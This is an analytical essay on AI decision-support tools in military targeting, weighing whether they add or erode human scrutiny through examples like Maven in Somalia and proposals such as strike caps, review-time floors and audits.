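Joseph Votel, a retired general who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his forces had often left "a lot of information on the floor" because they had too few analysts to process it. If nobody watches the drone video of a target, the attackers may miss a family in the courtyard. Votel favours using AI in target selection because it can go through far more data than people can.

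The IDF makes a similar case. It says its tools are used only at the intelligence stage, where they bring relevant material to an analyst and free people to concentrate on "assessment, verification, and decision-making". The army's usual approvals, with legal advice, come afterwards. Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025), in *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, quote an army statement that the tools produce more targets faster, "but not at the expense of accuracy", and have often helped to minimise civilian casualties. The army told the Washington Post, in a statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post, that compiling information more effectively makes the process more accurate. Neither statement, as quoted, includes figures. Having more data helps only if the data are good, and Human Rights Watch found that four of the army's digital tools relied on "faulty data and inexact approximations".

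The ICRC accepts part of the argument, with conditions. Stewart and Hinds report its conclusion that tools which gather and analyse information more quickly and widely could well help people make decisions that reduce the danger to civilians, provided that staff check the output against several sources and the tools do not replace human judgement. Stewart and Hinds also mention software designed specifically to protect civilians, for example by recognising the emblems on hospitals and ambulances. On a general page about military AI, however, the ICRC warns that these technologies "often increase risks and cause significant harm". This warning concerns their effects so far, so it is compatible with the conclusion that such tools could help protect civilians.

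AI could increase scrutiny of the man whom software gave 85 points for sharing a chat group with a militant. Software could also translate the group's messages and bring up the ones about water deliveries, which a hurried analyst would never have opened. But someone has to set it to look for such messages. A search for links to militants and a search for innocent explanations can return different messages from the same phone, and a reviewer who sees only the results of the first search has more evidence but is no better able to find a mistake.

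### Software that looks for civilians

Palantir has built tools for the second kind of search. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the company's Collateral Concern Check draws a circle around a proposed target and searches datasets for schools, hospitals, housing and similar places inside it. The datasets always include a global no-strike list of protected sites. The user chooses the other datasets, the size of the circle and how many times the check must run before a strike.

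A related program, Target Workbench, has optional AI that scans less structured material, such as aid workers' reports, photographs and social media posts, for signs of civilians. A targeting officer confirms or rejects what it finds, and the check can then include the confirmed results.

Even a hurried reviewer has a reason to stop if a search shows a primary school 40 metres from the aim point. An empty result is only as reliable as the data searched, and the no-strike list can be out of date, which is one reason Palantir wants to add newer sources. If the Minab school was missing from that list, a search of the list alone would have missed it and might have reassured the reviewer.

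Widening the search circle from 100 metres to 300 covers nine times the area, and in a dense city it could return nine times as many sites for someone to review. Staff who are short of time therefore have a reason to keep the circle small.

The US Air Force has also commissioned an AI assistant for military lawyers. According to Potomac Officers Club's *VISIMO Lands Air Force Contract to Develop AI Tool for Judge Advocates*, VISIMO won a first-phase contract to develop the tool with West Point, drawing on legal experts at the academy's Lieber Institute. The tool would use language processing and image recognition to help lawyers analyse targets for legal review. A first-phase contract pays for early development, so the award is not evidence that any lawyer has used the tool on a real target.

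VISIMO presents the tool mainly as a way to save time. Its chief data scientist said that the largely manual review of the use of force puts troops in danger, and the company expects the tool to help lawyers keep up with modern combat. It also suggested a civilian version for public defenders, citing a study in which they spent less than six minutes on average on some guilty pleas. Such a tool might help a lawyer find the relevant page in that time, but it might also lead the lawyer's employer to assign more cases.

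### An assistant for a shrinking staff

Congress requires the Department of War (the current name of the Department of Defense) to maintain a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. The department's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026), which covers the year to September 2025, describes two tools the center has built. One adds a layer of information about civilians to the shared map that commanders see in Maven. Staff can use the tool for targeting, intelligence and planning as well as for civilian protection.

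The other is a prototype AI assistant that draws on the center's material about preventing civilian harm. Civil affairs staff achieved the reported 97% time saving with this tool in an exercise of the 18th Airborne Corps. Three other corps asked for access. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* describes the saving as a cut in the time needed for civilian assessments, but the department claims only that staff validated information about the civilian environment faster. Such information, for example that a district contains a clinic and 4,000 residents, is only one input to an estimate of how many people a strike would kill.

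The center's staff fell from about 40 to nine in the same year. The report calls this a cut of about two-thirds, although its figures make it 78%. The department attributes the cut to changed priorities. It also reduced civilian-protection budgets and posts elsewhere, though some commands kept part of their teams. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, according to The Intercept.

A current defence official told The Intercept that the Maven layer gives civilians better protection. Wes Bryant, who ran the center's harm assessments until the department pushed him out, said that its work now has little or no influence on operations. Both could be right if commanders have a better map but fewer specialists who can challenge how they use it. In an earlier operation, Central Command included in its targeting process analysts of the civilian environment and a "red team", a group that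 tests a plan by arguing against it. An AI assistant can supply a red team with facts, but someone still has to argue that the target may be wrong.

### Where the saved time goes

Whether software increases scrutiny depends largely on how a force uses the time it saves. The ten hypothetical reviewers have 7,200 minutes a day between them. If each target takes 60 minutes, 50 to gather the evidence and 10 to judge it, they can review 120 targets a day. Software then cuts the gathering to five minutes.

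Judging time per target = (staff minutes ÷ targets) − gathering minutes per target

| Choice | Targets a day | Minutes gathering, each | Minutes judging, each | Minutes judging, in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 120 | 50 | 10 | 1,200 |
| Keep the number of targets | 120 | 5 | 55 | 6,600 |
| Keep the judging time | 480 | 5 | 10 | 4,800 |
| Review 1,000 targets | 1,000 | 5 | 2.2 | 2,200 |

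If the force keeps to 120 targets, the argument is clearly right, because each target gets more than five times as much judgement as before. At 480, each gets the same ten minutes as before, perhaps with a better file. At 1,000, each gets 2.2 minutes, less than a quarter of the earlier time. A spokesperson could still truthfully say that AI had nearly doubled the total time people spend on judgement, but Article 57 requires verification of each target, so the larger total doesn't help a family whose house was judged in 2.2 minutes. At 1,440 targets, reviewers would have no time left for judgement.

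One argument for the software is that a reviewer may learn more in two minutes from a good file than in ten minutes from a poor one. However, a hurried reviewer may also rely more on the software's suggestion.

Armed forces have not published how long staff spend judging each target before and after they adopt such tools. Their public remarks mostly describe speed and volume. The department's report says the assistant conserved "critical staff bandwidth for other tasks" but does not name them. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that US forces used AI to manage enormous amounts of data quickly in an opening assault that Admiral Cooper described as nearly "double the scale" of the one on Iraq in 2003. Neither report proves that reviewers had less time per target, because the forces could have added staff or relied on files prepared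 earlier.

Deptula told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he supports tools for finding civilians near a target, but would not use them against an invasion fleet crossing from China to Taiwan. This is reasonable for ships at sea, but it means that one of the best-known supporters of these tools does not expect them to provide scrutiny in the war with the most targets. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group, thinks AI could improve armed forces' record on civilian casualties, but sees a tension between its speed and the need to assess thoroughly who is near a target.

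### Work that software cannot shorten

Stewart and Hinds doubt that speeding up the earlier steps will give commanders more time to be patient at the end, partly because some checks take a fixed time. To learn a place's pattern of life, meaning who comes and goes and when, someone has to watch it for as long as the pattern takes to appear. In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, and the head of Central Command said his forces had not had time to establish such a pattern. Older footage would not have solved the problem, because the Taliban takeover and the evacuation had changed how people moved around the city.

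Software could watch twenty houses at once, work that might otherwise take twenty analysts, but it could not complete a day's observation of any of them in an hour. Even the 55 minutes of judgement in the example may therefore be of little use for a house with unknown residents unless the force also postpones the strike.

Machine-gathered evidence also needs checking. An Israeli intelligence officer told Mednick and colleagues that he had seen targeting mistakes based on incorrect machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew. The army says that an Arabic speaker is supposed to check translations, but listening to the original call is an extra step. A reviewer with 55 minutes could listen to 20 minutes of calls and have 35 left for everything else, but a reviewer with ten minutes could not finish the calls. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* predicts that commanders would want several people to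 cross-check the software's output, which would cancel at least some of the time saved.

A decision that protects civilians does not always depend on more data. Houston Cantwell, a retired US Air Force general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine about escorting an army convoy that came under fire from four directions in an Afghan town in 2010. He said the law and the rules of engagement allowed him to bomb the buildings the fire was coming from. But he could see that the fire was not destroying vehicles or killing soldiers, and he worried about the people in neighbouring houses. He held off, and 15 minutes later a gunship with more suitable weapons dealt with the attackers. Time saved on paperwork is valuable if people spend it on decisions like this one.

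### Early Maven in Somalia

If AI protects civilians, fewer of them should die when militaries use it. Shabibi (2026) looked for this effect in Somalia in *Maven's dawn*, a study by Airwars and The Intercept. The US military introduced Maven there in December 2017, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. At that stage, Maven was still image-recognition software for drone video.

Airwars has recorded alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007. The study compared Airwars' records for the two years before Maven arrived with those for the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the published study, gives the counts needed to calculate deaths per strike.

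| Measure | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum count | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the additional deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the increase in strikes accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from a higher rate. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose from one in seven to one in five, but only about nine strikes did so in the first period, so chance alone could explain the rise.

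Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm, but does not claim that Maven caused the increase. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and Shabibi calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. Shabibi also identifies two other likely causes of the increase. The Trump administration let officers lower down the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors.

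The most important of the other changes was to the rules of engagement. President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017 (The Intercept, 2020). Nine months before Maven arrived, this removed the requirement that strikes there be made only with near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Amnesty International describes US air strikes in Somalia as infrequent from 2011 until March 2017, and ACLED, which collects data on political violence, dates a dramatic escalation from July 2017. Civilians were also harmed under the looser rules before Maven arrived. Amnesty found that three civilian men were killed on 12 November 2017 after going out to work in their fields (The Intercept, 2019). US Africa Command, which runs the operations in Somalia, said that a retired general had misdescribed its targeting standards,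 but it would not give details.

Based on the command's own figures, the campaign also appears to have grown before Maven arrived. The command counted 35 strikes in 2017 and 47 in 2018, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019). If at least 24 of the 35 came in the second half of 2017, US forces were already striking at the 2018 rate. The command attributed the increase to more capable Somali partner forces.

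The study's earlier period therefore combines about 15 months under the strict rules with nine under the looser ones, while the later period is entirely under the looser ones. The change in rules and the decision to escalate could explain the whole increase. Maven may still have contributed, since it was meant partly to find more targets and speed up strikes. The comparison cannot show what would have happened without Maven, so it may also have prevented some deaths that the looser rules would have caused. The results neither support nor refute the claim that early Maven protected civilians.

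They are also weak evidence about current tools. By Manson's account, the first Maven models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy, and at times less than 10%, in unfamiliar terrain and difficult conditions. Bot Mutiny notes that the study does not apply those figures to Somalia, where the military had recorded the drone footage used to train the first models. Palantir, which took over much of the work after Google withdrew in 2018, told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's "superior technology" is critical to protecting civilians in war.

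A 2019 strike in Syria shows how better detection can fail to increase scrutiny. During the raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, the Maven software detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi recounts that the attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and has not released the results of a second review. Maven had improved detection, as its supporters promise, but on Barakat's account it gave the commander another vehicle to attack without showing who was inside.

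### A comparison that would settle the matter

Separate tests are needed to determine whether the tools help reviewers catch mistakes and whether forces that adopt the tools leave reviewers enough time to do so.

An experiment could answer the first question. Researchers would give trained targeting staff the same files, some with planted errors. Half the staff would use the software and half would not, with the same time per file. The researchers would count how many errors each group caught and how many lawful targets it wrongly refused. Repeating the test at 55, 10 and two minutes per file would show to what extent better files make up for lost time. Armed forces could do this in an exercise like the one they used to test the civilian-protection assistant.

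Answering the second question requires records from operations. A force could introduce a tool at some headquarters before others, while keeping the rules of engagement and the types of target the same. It would log review times, rejections, and whether staff used the tool for each strike. Investigators who did not know which strikes involved the tool would then establish the harm to civilians. They would need to report the number of strikes as well as the harm from each, because a tool that halves the harm per strike still leads to 50% more harm if the force triples its strikes.

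For this comparison, researchers would need about 900 strikes in each group to detect a fall from 20% to 15% in the share of strikes that harm civilians, using the usual statistical standards. The Somali records contain 217 strikes in total. Researchers could compare the strikes of March to December 2017 with later ones, so that the looser rules applied to both groups, but this would make the first group even smaller.

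The Iran campaign had enough strikes for such a test, but the US military lacks much of the information on harm. According to The Intercept, Cooper said in May 2026 that the military had no means of corroborating reports of strikes on hospitals and schools, and that he knew of one active civilian casualty investigation after 13,629 munitions had been used. The Pentagon had stopped work on a shared database of civilian harm in 2025. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Africa Command also stopped releasing casualty estimates in 2025.

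A study commissioned by the Civilian Protection Center suggests that in large wars, the military may have to assess civilian harm for a whole campaign instead of incident by incident. This would save staff time and could help leaders weigh the campaign's total harm. But a campaign-wide total does not link deaths to particular strikes, so nobody could use it to find out whether the file behind a strike had received 55 minutes of judgement or only two minutes.

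## Proposals for matching strikes to review capacity

A force can limit how many files it gives its reviewers even if it can't say how long they spend on each one. Human Rights Watch wants states to stop basing targeting decisions on AI until certain conditions are met, including that the speed and scale of the systems are within "the cognitive capacities of users". It does not put a number on those capacities. One way to do so would be to cap strikes according to the number of qualified reviewers.

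### A cap on strikes

The high command would set a minimum review time for each kind of target, and each headquarters could then strike only as many targets as its reviewers had time to examine. At 30 minutes for a house and two minutes for a tank in open country, the ten hypothetical reviewers could handle 200 houses and 600 tanks in a day, or 240 houses and no tanks. A single number for all targets would be too strict for tanks or too lax for houses.

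Capping strikes at the number reviewers can assess would delay attacks when many targets appear at once. An enemy who knew the limits could also use decoys to take up reviewers' time, so a force would have to keep the figures secret and hold some reviewers in reserve. A headquarters that wanted to evade the cap could count clerks as qualified reviewers or list a whole block of houses as one target, so someone outside the command would have to check both the reviewers' qualifications and the way targets are counted.

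The bills introduced in the US Senate in 2026 contain no such cap. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) finds that none of them deals with the pace and scale of AI-enabled operations, and says the US military tends to resist restrictions on either.

### The five-second floor

A minimum decision time would apply to each decision instead of capping the day's total strikes. The policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik proposes in *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, that Congress require at least five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the attack. This would be the default for non-urgent decisions to attack people, vehicles or ships. It would not apply to systems that shoot down incoming rockets and shells, and commanders could waive it for operational need. They could also require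 a longer delay where many civilians are present or the target is ambiguous.

The figure comes mainly from studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars. With less than about three seconds, drivers could not form a minimal picture of the situation, and their understanding kept improving up to about seven. For an upper bound, Viteznik cites combat research in which identification suffered when position updates arrived about ten seconds late. She also cites the Patriot missile crew that shot down an allied Tornado during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when the operator had less than ten seconds. She concedes that this does not prove a five-second floor would have prevented the mistake.

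This evidence concerns how quickly people notice what is in front of them. It applies to a naval officer watching a boat approach, but has very little bearing on reviewing a list of houses. An officer who took five seconds per target could approve 8,640 in a 12-hour shift, more than eight times the roughly 1,000 that US forces struck on the first day in Iran. The 20-second checks that B. described were four times as long as the five-second floor.

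A five-second wait would hardly affect a planned strike. A force could still avoid it by calling more decisions urgent, or by showing an officer sixty recommendations on one screen so that all the countdowns ran at the same time.

### Whether a time floor proves that anyone assessed the case

Even a minimum review time of 30 minutes would not prove that anyone had assessed the case, because a reviewer can wait without reading the file. But a short recorded time can rule out an assessment. Someone who approved a file after five seconds, for example, cannot have listened to the ten-minute call it was based on. Approvals faster than the minimum could therefore count as unreviewed, but those that met it would still need other evidence of a review.

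Amoroso and colleagues judge human control by what the person is able to do. "Meaningful human control" began as a demand concerning autonomous weapons, and they extend it to decision-support systems because the person who formally decides may have no real chance of finding a mistake. Under their test, decision-makers must be able to:

- assess whether the software's inferences are true;
- form a considered and well-informed judgement of its recommendations;
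- evaluate the likely real-world effects of acting on them;
- filter its information and advice.

An officer who sees a score of 85 but cannot open the messages behind it fails this test, even with an hour to decide.

To put the test into practice, Amoroso and colleagues propose software that slows people down at the most serious decisions and flags cases where they may be relying on it too much. They also want armed forces to define who is responsible for what, from design to use, and to train operators to question the output. They would put these measures in a treaty or, failing that, in national doctrine and military manuals. The test sets no numbers, so a force could claim to meet it after a short training course. It is most useful as a guide to what an auditor should look for.

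An article on The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional discussion, proposes a procedure that would leave better evidence. Before an AI-recommended strike, the legal adviser would discuss five questions with the commander. One asks whether the force can identify the target as lawful on evidence independent of the AI, and another asks where the data came from. But in the article's scenario the adviser has 30 seconds, or six per question, so the answers could easily become rote.

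### Expiry dates and stricter review near civilians

An expiry date on each target file would stop a force from using the file after that date until someone renewed it. The intelligence agency would set how long files stay valid for each type of target, perhaps years for a runway and days for a house, and the targeting software would keep expired files off strike lists.

An expiry rule could leave a military short of valid targets at the start of a war. If files expired after four years, the agency in the earlier example, whose analysts can renew only 2,000 a year, would never have more than 8,000 of its 20,000 files valid. Staff could also evade the rule by rereading an old entry and changing the date, which would have kept the Minab school on the list. Renewal should therefore require evidence collected since the last review and a search for colleagues' objections.

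The Cove proposes the milder measure of flagging recommendations whose training data are suspect, for example because a partner supplied them. The flag would add paperwork and could trigger a later review, but it would not stop the strike. Commanders reportedly bypassed such warnings before the Minab strike, which is a good reason to prefer blocking strikes that rely on suspect data.

Legal approval of the software can also go out of date. Assaad and Dorsey argue in *Designing Lawful Military AI* (2025) that a single review before deployment is not enough for systems that change afterwards, and that a new use may need a new review, as when operators began using Maven for targeting.

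The Cove suggests that a second person approve any AI-recommended strike near civilians if the expected harm exceeds a threshold. Each unit would choose the threshold, the second person's rank and the longest permitted delay. Like the rule that sends risky strikes to a general, this check would probably miss a family home recorded as a headquarters.

A rule that covered every building in a residential area would catch that mistake. In a city as dense as Gaza, though, it would cover almost every target, so the second reviewer would have almost as long a queue as the first. The force would then have to find more reviewers or strike less. A headquarters could also evade the rule by drawing the residential areas too narrowly, so an office outside the command should draw them.

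### Logs and audits

Investigators can't check any of this without records. Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* recounts that the Pentagon, when asked about 2024 strikes in Iraq that reportedly involved AI and killed civilians, said it was not possible to determine whether AI had been used.

Keeping a log of review times, sources consulted and reasons for rejections would impose little military burden, though the log would be valuable to an enemy who obtained it. Reviewers could inflate their review times by leaving files open during lunch, or their lists of sources by clicking through documents without reading them. If superiors expected a certain share of rejections, some reviewers would reject files at random.

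The *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, a bill introduced in the U.S. Senate by Mark Kelly, would require enough records of target selection and operators' actions to allow a review after an attack. It would also protect operators who report concerns from reprisal. The Pentagon would keep a central record of incidents, modelled on aviation safety reporting. This record would include cases in which AI selected a target contrary to the rules of engagement, even if no attack followed, so it could show how often people catch such mistakes. However, the duty to keep targeting records applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", which gives the Pentagon considerable discretion.

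Audits would show whether approved targets were what reviewers thought they were. Suppose auditors pick 300 of 13,000 strikes at random and find that six hit the wrong object. The share of all strikes that hit the wrong object is probably between 0.7% and 4.3%, or very roughly 100 to 560 strikes. At two working days per strike, 30 auditors could finish in 20 working days, and the main military drawback would be that they were unavailable for other work. The sample has to be random because a force that audits only the strikes that attract complaints will learn little about strikes in places without journalists.

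A command could also evade an audit by choosing its own auditors or withholding the results. The Cove proposes that the unit itself review its AI-derived strikes and pass the records up to its formation. Shoker and Dorsey want independent oversight that can audit both the software's performance and how people use it.

### Testing people and software together

Shoker and Dorsey argue that states should have to prove before deployment that these systems can operate within the law. They would test the model together with its data, interface, operators and command structure, at the pace of real operations. Just Security reports that in early tests Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. Those figures don't measure how many of Maven's mistakes an analyst would catch when reviewing 100 files or 1,000.

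To set a strike cap, testers could plant errors in the files used in an exercise and give reviewers files at an increasing pace until they caught fewer than, say, nine errors in ten. The cap for that headquarters and that version of the software would be the fastest pace at which reviewers still met that standard.

The force would have to give up staff time for the exercise and repeat it after every significant update. It could cheat by testing its best people on easy files, or by working at ten times the tested pace once a war began. Someone could detect the faster pace from the logs, but only if they had access to them.

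### The official position in December 2026

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, reissued in 2023, requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not specify how much time or information such judgment takes. The Cove compares it with British and NATO wording, such as "appropriate human oversight", which is no more specific.

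Senators introduced six bills on military AI in May and June 2026. Just Security describes these provisions, among others:

| Bill | Sponsors | Provision most relevant to target review |
|---|---|---|
| RAIDA Act | Coons, Reed | Sort AI capabilities by the human judgment they need |
| HALO Act | Schiff | Name an accountable commander for each engagement or class of engagements |
| AI Guardrails Act | Slotkin | Ban lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment, with a waiver |
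| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Gillibrand | Send uncertain outputs for further human review |
| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act | Kelly | Keep records of target selection and operators' actions |
| WARP Act | Kelly, Cotton | Study how AI affects the people who use it |

Parts of these bills went into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. That version would require training in how to question and override AI outputs, and would sort AI systems into two risk tiers with different levels of human judgment. The tiers apply to systems rather than targets, so a strike on a house would not necessarily get more scrutiny than a strike on a tank.

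The House version would extend Directive 3000.09 to software used for "operational planning, target development, weaponeering, or engagement recommendation", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. This would bring systems like Maven clearly within the policy. The two chambers usually pass a compromise in December or January. Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers on 22 October to include safeguards, so the outcome was apparently still open then.

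Oliverio reported on a hearing in Washington on 16 September at which witnesses doubted that human approval is enough. It was almost certainly the one announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The notice lists five witnesses: Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch, and Joe Chapa of the University of Massachusetts Boston. It lists nobody from the Pentagon or a company that makes targeting software.

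United Nations talks do not appear to have produced a binding rule on decision-support systems. A General Assembly resolution of December 2025 led to informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June 2026, and Human Rights Watch prepared its proposals for those exchanges. The resolution reported in Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* does not concern decision support. On 25 November a UN committee approved a draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, but EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) notes that the draft covers only non-military uses.

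### Opponents who ignore the limits

Binding limits could favour an opponent that ignores them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) explains that a force gains an advantage if it can observe, decide and act faster than its adversary. Viteznik accepts that even a five-second minimum would be a disadvantage against Chinese or Russian systems that attack at machine speed. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, supports congressional oversight but told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it would be hard to loosen restrictions quickly enough as the software improved.

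Viteznik replies that her floor exempts the most urgent defences and allows waivers, and that US forces already work with delays in their data links. More broadly, under Article 51 of Additional Protocol I, one side's violations do not release the other from its duties towards civilians, including the precautions in Article 57. A force bound by the Protocol has therefore already agreed to accept any advantage an opponent may gain by skipping those precautions.

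This answer covers only the checks that the law already requires. A daily cap on strikes that stopped a force from attacking verified warships would go beyond those checks, and the objection to it would be strong. A treaty could bind both sides to the same cap, but inspectors would find review times much harder to verify than missile counts.

A cap based on review time would avoid most of this problem. At two minutes per target, the ten reviewers could clear 3,600 ships, tanks and launchers in a day, in line with the "thousands" of daily targets that Deptula expects in a war with China.
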